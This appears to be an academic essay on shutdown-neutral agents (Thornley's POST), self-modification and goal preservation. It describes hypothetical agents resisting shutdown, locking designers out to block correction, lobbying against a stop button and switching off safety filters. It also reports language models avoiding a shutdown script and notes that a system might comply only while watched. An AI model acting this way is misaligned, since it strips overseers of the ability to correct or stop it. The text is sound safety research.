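Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can exploit an opportunity and earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or invest and earn nothing now and $3 later. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley fills the gap with *Neutrality+*, under which the agent calculates the expected utility of an option $X$ at each length $l$ and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is:

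$$V(X) = \sum_l u_l(X_l).$$

Exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The derivation first assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which gives a separate utility function for each length. To put these functions on a common scale, the designer trains the agent to give a dollar the same weight whether shutdown is early or late. This is done by making the agent indifferent between two lotteries, each with a 50% chance of early shutdown and a 50% chance of late shutdown. One pays $1 only if shutdown is early, and the other pays $1 only if it is late.

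We can write each option as a pair of payoffs, with the payoff after early shutdown first. Investing is (0, 3) and exploiting is (1, 1). Under neutrality, the agent prefers investing to a lottery that pays (0, 2.5) with both lengths equally likely, because investing pays the same after early shutdown and more after late shutdown. The common scale makes the agent indifferent between that lottery and one that pays (1.2, 1.3) with the same chances, because the second only moves $1.20 from one length to the other. Under neutrality, the agent also prefers the second lottery to exploiting, because it pays more at both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting. With more than two lengths, the proof repeats the middle step and uses a weak form of independence.

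An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. By changing the common scale, a designer can make the agent act as if early shutdown had any fixed probability.

### What a complete utility function would lose

Giving the stopped history any fixed utility brings back the original problem. If that utility is 10, an agent that maximizes expected utility prevents the request when the task is worth more than 12 and provokes it when the task is worth less than 8, unless its utility function also penalizes interference directly. The POST agent leaves the request alone in every case because it assigns no fixed utility to the stopped history.

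Neutrality+ ranks all the lotteries that a deployed agent is likely to face, which gives some hope of rewriting it, but the ranking violates independence. In Thornley's counterexample, option X has an 80% chance of early shutdown with $1 earned and a 20% chance of late shutdown with $6. Option Y has a 20% chance of early shutdown with $1 and an 80% chance of late shutdown with $5. The agent prefers X because it earns the same amount if shutdown is early and more if shutdown is late.

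Suppose we mix each option equally with a third, which guarantees late shutdown with only $1 earned. Given late shutdown, the mixture with X pays $1.83 on average and the mixture with Y pays $2.78, so the agent switches to the mixture with Y. As with the Allais choices, no utility function over the histories can represent both preferences.

A rewriting in terms of beliefs does better, because an expected-utility maximizer with a fixed false belief about when shutdown will happen would make the same choices. Thornley considers this riskier than POST, because the agent could discover its mistake or revise its other beliefs to fit the false one. A POST agent, by contrast, can know exactly what cutting the cable would do.

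Another worry is that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a suitable rule for eliminating options protects such agents from every sequence of trades that would force a loss on them.

### Objections to the proposal

A neutral agent can be reckless, because it doesn't treat early shutdown as a bad outcome. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Early shutdown is 1% likely if it works and 99% likely if it steals, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain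 it to care about the law. This reply is reasonable when the damage is small and reversible, but retraining doesn't help if the first reckless act is a disaster.

Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, the agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores its power to get a longer run. Thornley anticipates the comparison and points out that the tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas the POST agent has no preference between its short and long histories. The agent therefore isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer the longer history, and Thorstad is right that the user's loss has no upper limit.

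The loss is limited because Thornley defines length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal. A rubbish-collecting robot that waits for cars to pass reduces its risk of destruction without changing when that signal comes. In his example, waiting has an expected utility of 3 and crossing at once has an expected utility of 2, so the robot waits.

More troubling, a neutral agent sometimes resists shutdown. Suppose that avoiding shutdown by cutting the cable would show the agent that it is more capable than it thought, so that it expects 14 units in that case instead of 9. Under Neutrality+, leaving the cable alone scores 0 + 10 = 10, and cutting it scores −1 + 14 = 13. Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even better evidence of ability, so the agent will make a feeble attempt. In his version of the case, this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown from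 10% to 10.01%, but the reply is reassuring only if feeble attempts usually fail.

Another of Thornley's cases also involves managing the news. The agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss brings good news. If the robot costs nothing, it raises the agent's score from 4.5 to 5.33, so the agent builds it. But any cost paid at the start counts at both lengths, so a price above about 42 cents deters the agent. Thornley adds that neutral agents choose the cheapest method available, which people will probably notice because hiding it would cost more.

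An agent may also block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

### Experiments so far

Developers can train an agent to satisfy POST by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length and preventing it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* argues for this method, and Thornley reports that it works in simple settings.

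Thorstad describes a further study from 2026, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Each world had a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers scored how evenly the agents chose between the available game lengths, and what fraction of the coins obtainable in that time they collected. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

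Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An agent that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability, then collects every coin it can, gets the maximum score for both usefulness and evenness and averages 5.5 coins. An agent that always extends the game gets ten coins but scores zero for evenness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. Choosing lengths evenly is also different from refusing to give up anything for a longer run, and Thornley needs the extra principle about costly shifts to infer the second from the first.

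Tests of language models have mostly used instructions instead of new preferences. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%.

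Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would soon replace them. Thorstad concludes that much of the original resistance came from unclear requests. He also notes that carrying on in these tests would have done no significant harm, so the tests provide little evidence of how a model would respond to a request when the stakes are high.

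## Whether a departure written as a preference survives self-modification

The agents discussed so far keep the choice rule and utility function that their designers gave them. A more capable agent might change either one, by editing its own program or by building another system to take over its work. This possibility is behind the main argument for writing caution or deference into the utility function:

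1. An agent that can change itself compares possible successors by its present utility function.
2. A successor that departs from expected-utility maximization will sometimes pick an option with lower expected utility than another one it could have had.
3. The agent will therefore replace the departure with expected-utility maximization.
4. A successor with a different utility function will work towards something else, which usually means lower expected utility by the present function.
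5. The agent will therefore protect its utility function, including any caution or deference in it.

If the risk-weighting agent judges successors by its utility function alone, it should prefer one that takes the running gamble, because that successor gets 5.5 units on average instead of 5. The exponential agent values the same successor at only 4.06 units, so it has no reason to give up its caution.

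### Why agents would protect their goals

The claim that agents protect their goals goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will guard their utility functions against modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that a change to a system's software affects everything it does afterwards, so even a subtle shift in its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. For example, a system that loves books might accept a suggestion from an arsonist and spend its future burning them.

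In the talk, Omohundro also expects a self-modifying system to remove all its departures if this doesn't take too many resources. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own program can look for every possible weakness. His argument relies on the claim that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, but Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album contradicts this.

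Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. So an agent that values caution may still give up some of that caution if it expects to lose more by refusing.

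*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof that an agent will not modify its utility function, provided that it changes itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop that condition and show that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses | Future behaviour it predicts | Result |
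|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Either its present policy or its successor's | Changes its goals to something trivial |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its successor's policy | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug. An ignorant agent might use it by accident, because it doesn't predict that its later moves would change. A realistic agent predicts that its successor would stop trying to win, so it keeps its current function. Whether an agent compares successors by its present utility function depends on its design. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximize their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning,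 have an incentive to change their goals.

Their proof starts with an agent whose policy is already optimal, so it doesn't show that an agent with a departure will remove it. They give one example of how such a removal could happen. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Exploring this way usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

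### Does a satisficer want to become a maximizer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that an agent that accepts any sufficiently good plan will also drop its departure. He starts from the inequality

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}].$$

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximizer does at least as well unless others penalize it for being one. Without such a penalty, a satisficer that has a complicated plan for reaching its threshold would also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. If rewriting itself is simple, this may be easier than carrying out the original plan.

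The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that it is necessary. One commenter asked why the agent wouldn't remain a satisficer if that is also good enough. If both options reach the threshold, the outcome depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable options. An agent that takes the simplest one may turn itself into a maximizer, while an agent that keeps its program whenever doing so reaches the threshold will not.

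Armstrong replied that an agent that remains a satisficer may miss its threshold, and another commenter gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can refuse them and get 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects only 8.5 on average. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and get 10, so it would expect 9 on average. Sally must therefore change herself to reach her threshold.

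Even here she doesn't have to become a maximizer. If she raised her threshold to 10, she would refuse the 9 paperclips and get the same average. She could also choose a complete plan before the coin toss and stick to it. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that a satisficer that plans this way will already behave like a maximizer in many situations. A commenter added that the two still differ when several plans reach the threshold, because the satisficer can then choose among them by its original method.

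A commenter also objected that Armstrong's model assumes its conclusion. Armstrong gives the satisficer a maximizer's utility function and puts the threshold outside it, so the agent treats the threshold as an unnecessary constraint. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can stop the law applying to him whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that a satisficer with the threshold in its utility function is just a maximizer with bounded utility, and the two agreed that their dispute was mostly about words. Where the threshold goes still matters to a designer, because the capped utility function may survive self-modification but never gave the agent a reason to stop at plan A.

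Some departures give an agent a reason not to become a maximizer. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes agents that maximize a function of expected utility, such as one that is highest when expected utility falls within a range. Suppose an agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 9 and 9.5. A maximizing successor would choose plan B, with an expected 9.999 paperclips, so the agent rejects that successor. But it could build the maximizer with a probability of 91% and otherwise do nothing, for an expected total of about 9.1. The post acknowledges as a weakness that the design permits randomizing between an extreme plan and a useless one.

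*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* adds that such an agent may avoid information. If it considers totals of 8 and 10.5 paperclips equally likely, its expectation is 9.25, which is within the range. Counting them would move the expectation outside the range either way, so the agent might refuse to count, or change itself so that it ignores the result.

### Judging a successor by the whole choice rule

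Choosing a successor is a choice, so an agent can apply its usual rule to it. If the risk-weighting agent will face the running gamble once, it uses that rule to value a gambling successor at 2.75 units and a cautious one at 5, so it stays cautious. The earlier conclusion that it would gain half a unit by changing relied on the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility when it edits itself, though it does so nowhere else.

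A quantilizer's rule can protect it in a similar way. Suppose the trusted people whose choices define its base distribution would build a maximizer once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 100,000 decisions, however much utility it assigns to the result. The protection weakens if the agent quantilizes each decision separately, because the risk can reach 1% over 1,000 decisions and a single failure may be permanent.

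Risk-weighting doesn't always protect itself either. Faced with 100 running gambles, the agent prefers accepting them all to declining them all, but it will decline each one if it chooses afresh every time. It therefore has a reason to build a successor that is less cautious at each step. How much less cautious depends on what else the successor will face. Suppose the series ends with one large gamble, between 500 units for certain and a 50% chance of 1,100:

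| Successor | Average total | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Declines everything, as the present agent would | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepts everything, to maximize expected units | 1,100 | 809 |
| Accepts the small gambles and declines the large one | 1,050 | 1,019 |

The agent would rather stay as it is than become an expected-utility maximizer, but it prefers the third successor to both. If the designer wanted only to prevent large overall losses, the safety property survives the change to that successor. But if each small gamble is a medical treatment for a different patient, the agent has removed the caution that the designer cared about.

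The exponential agent has no such reason to change, because its later choices already match the plan it prefers at the start. More generally, an agent doesn't need to bind its later self if it maximizes the expectation of a fixed utility function over whole histories and updates its beliefs in the standard way. This is a better argument for rewriting than the claim that agents will remove every departure, because it doesn't require an agent to judge its successor by a standard it uses for nothing else.

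### What the agent protects

If a utility function is wrong, protecting it preserves the error. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its initial function. They also discuss agents designed to update their utility function as they learn what people value. If such an agent judges the future by its initial function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

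Suppose the original policy refuses every gamble, and a trivial rewriting gives the new agent 1 point each time it acts as that policy would. The agent is about to receive 100 offers when the designers notice that 40 of them are excellent and try to correct it. If the agent lets them, its successor will accept those 40 and score 60. If the agent spends one step locking the designers out, it loses a point for that step, because the original policy never locks anyone out, but it scores 99 in total. The new agent therefore resists correction, which the original agent would not have done. The proof that following the original policy is always optimal assumed that nobody could change how the agent acts later.

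A preference may also survive but no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent. Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own source code, and predicts that it would treat this as a problem to work around. It might build other agents to do the modified computations, or add a new layer of software and change only that. This is consistent with his view that systems preserve their goals, because a system can keep its dislike of editing one program while building another, if its utility function doesn't mention the other program. Its designer would have to describe the unwanted result broadly enough to cover every such route.

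An agent also doesn't need to preserve its good behaviour in situations it never expects to reach. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee covers only the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that plans never to enter a laboratory could adopt a successor that would behave terribly there, since this wouldn't lower its expected utility. If somebody later carries the machine into the laboratory, the guarantee no longer helps.

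### Small errors that grow

Real agents are also imperfect maximizers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that accepts any action whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. This resembles a satisficer whose threshold is always just below the maximum. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies future earnings by a further factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. If it can modify itself, the most it may lose from step $t$ onwards, measured at that time, is

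$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

up to a constant factor.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the whole future is worth at most 10. Suppose the agent may choose any option within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the best. A self-modification that ruins everything from step 67 onwards lowers the value at the start by less than 0.01, because the agent discounts such distant losses heavily. The agent may therefore accept it. If it could not modify itself, it would still have to choose an option within 0.01 of the best when it reached step 67.

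Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. If the agent maximizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. It keeps acting on its slightly wrong function and sees no advantage in making that function worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect maximizer will deteriorate so badly. But they do show that an agent can lose a preference without preferring to lose it. A departure may also grow, since a small tolerance for second-best actions allows the agent to adopt a successor with a much larger tolerance.

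### Holtman's factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to write deference into a utility function so that the agent has a reason to protect it. His example agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, each petrol car scores −2. Without a correction, the agent diverts some of its production into lobbying to delay the button press.

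Holtman uses a version of utility indifference that adds the correction when people press the button. In his simulations, this stops the lobbying.

To study self-modification, Holtman makes the reward function part of the world, where the agent or something else can change it. At each step, the agent maximizes whatever reward function it finds there. It predicts that a successor will act on the successor's reward function, but it scores those actions by its own current one, as the "realistic" agents of Everitt and colleagues do. If nothing can alter an agent's reward function, the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman thinks this partly explains why Soares and colleagues found that their agents had no incentive to preserve their shutdown behaviour.

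The agent protects only the parts of the function that affect its choices. Before the button press, it is indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It rejects a rise to 2.5, which would make its successor switch to electric cars.

The correction also protects the rewards that apply after the press. Suppose the agent expects 20 points if nobody presses the button and 10 if somebody does. The correction adds 10 points after a press, so the total is 20 either way. Now suppose the agent could adopt a successor with different post-press rewards, which would earn only 6 points after a press by the original standard. The correction would still be 10, so the total after a press would fall to 16. The agent therefore rejects this successor if a press has any chance of happening. But the correction doesn't give the agent a reason to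 repair a fraying cable, since it protects only what the agent does after the signal arrives.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- **The reward function stays intact.** Among the agent's best actions, there is always one that leaves the function unchanged and stops anything else from changing it.
- **The rewards ignore which function the agent has.** A car earns the same number of points under a given reward function, whichever function the agent is using.
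- **The rest of the world ignores it too.** The same action has the same effects whichever function the agent is using.

Holtman also relies on engineering outside the proof. Pressing or disabling the button must use up some of the agent's resources, and its ordinary rewards must not give it a separate reason to do either. An extra penalty makes it keep the equipment it will need after the press. He expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can stop, but does not prove this.

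If we assume that the reward function stays intact, we assume much of what we want to find out. Holtman shows how this assumption can fail by adding a magical cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. In his simulation, the agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing the function raises the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. But too large a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites and give in to anyone who made even an implausible threat to alter its rewards.

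If the world does react to the agent's reward function, the agent can exploit the correction. It could build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected an agent using only the rewards that apply after the press. The real agent uses the combined function, so the device never operates. But the device might still lower the calculated value of the future after a press from 10 to 4, which would raise the correction from 10 to 16. The agent would then score 26 after a press instead of 20. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and proposes a more complicated correction to prevent it.

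### Constraints as one's own or as external

The comparison between a satisficer and an honest man who can switch off the law anticipated a later discussion on AI safety forums. People resent some constraints, such as needing a colleague's permission for a simple task, but feel that others are part of who they are, such as wanting to be kind to a partner. Psychologists call impulses that fit a person's self-image *ego-syntonic* and those that conflict with it *ego-dystonic*. People who fear that an AI will discard its constraints as it improves itself may be assuming that it will treat them all as impositions. But a trained preference about how to act could be as much the agent's own as a preference about results.

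To predict whether a constraint will last, we need to know whether the agent uses it when comparing plans, including plans to change itself. This is a different question from whether the constraint is in the agent's utility function or its choice rule. The risk-weighting agent that faces a single gamble keeps its caution, even though its utility function doesn't contain any. The system with a revulsion to editing its code still looks for a way around that revulsion, which is one of its goals.

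Suppose two software assistants can finish a task by a permitted method worth 10 units or a forbidden method worth 12. One assistant subtracts 5 units from any plan that uses the forbidden method. The other ranks plans only by how well they complete the task, while a separate filter blocks forbidden actions. Both use the permitted method. Now suppose they can switch the filter off, which loses 1 unit, and the filter doesn't block changes to its own settings. The first assistant values switching it off and using the forbidden method at 12 − 1 − 5 = 6, so it still prefers the permitted method. The second values the same plan at 12 − 1 = 11, so it switches the filter off.

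A test could not distinguish these assistants if the filter is fixed. Researchers would have to give a trained system apparent control over the constraint, in a setting where the system can do no damage, and see what it would give up to keep or remove the constraint. They could also ask the system to configure a helper. A system that treats the constraint as its own should give the helper the same constraint, and shouldn't use the helper to get the forbidden result indirectly.

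However, a capable system might recognize such a test. If it expects people to retrain it for removing a constraint, it has a reason to keep the constraint while they are watching, even if it would remove the constraint later. Researchers could also look for evidence inside the system. If they found the part that represents a forbidden result, they could suppress it and observe whether the system ranks its plans differently or only stops blocking some of them after ranking them. A change in the ranking would suggest that the constraint is part of how the system evaluates its options, and so also how it would evaluate a successor.
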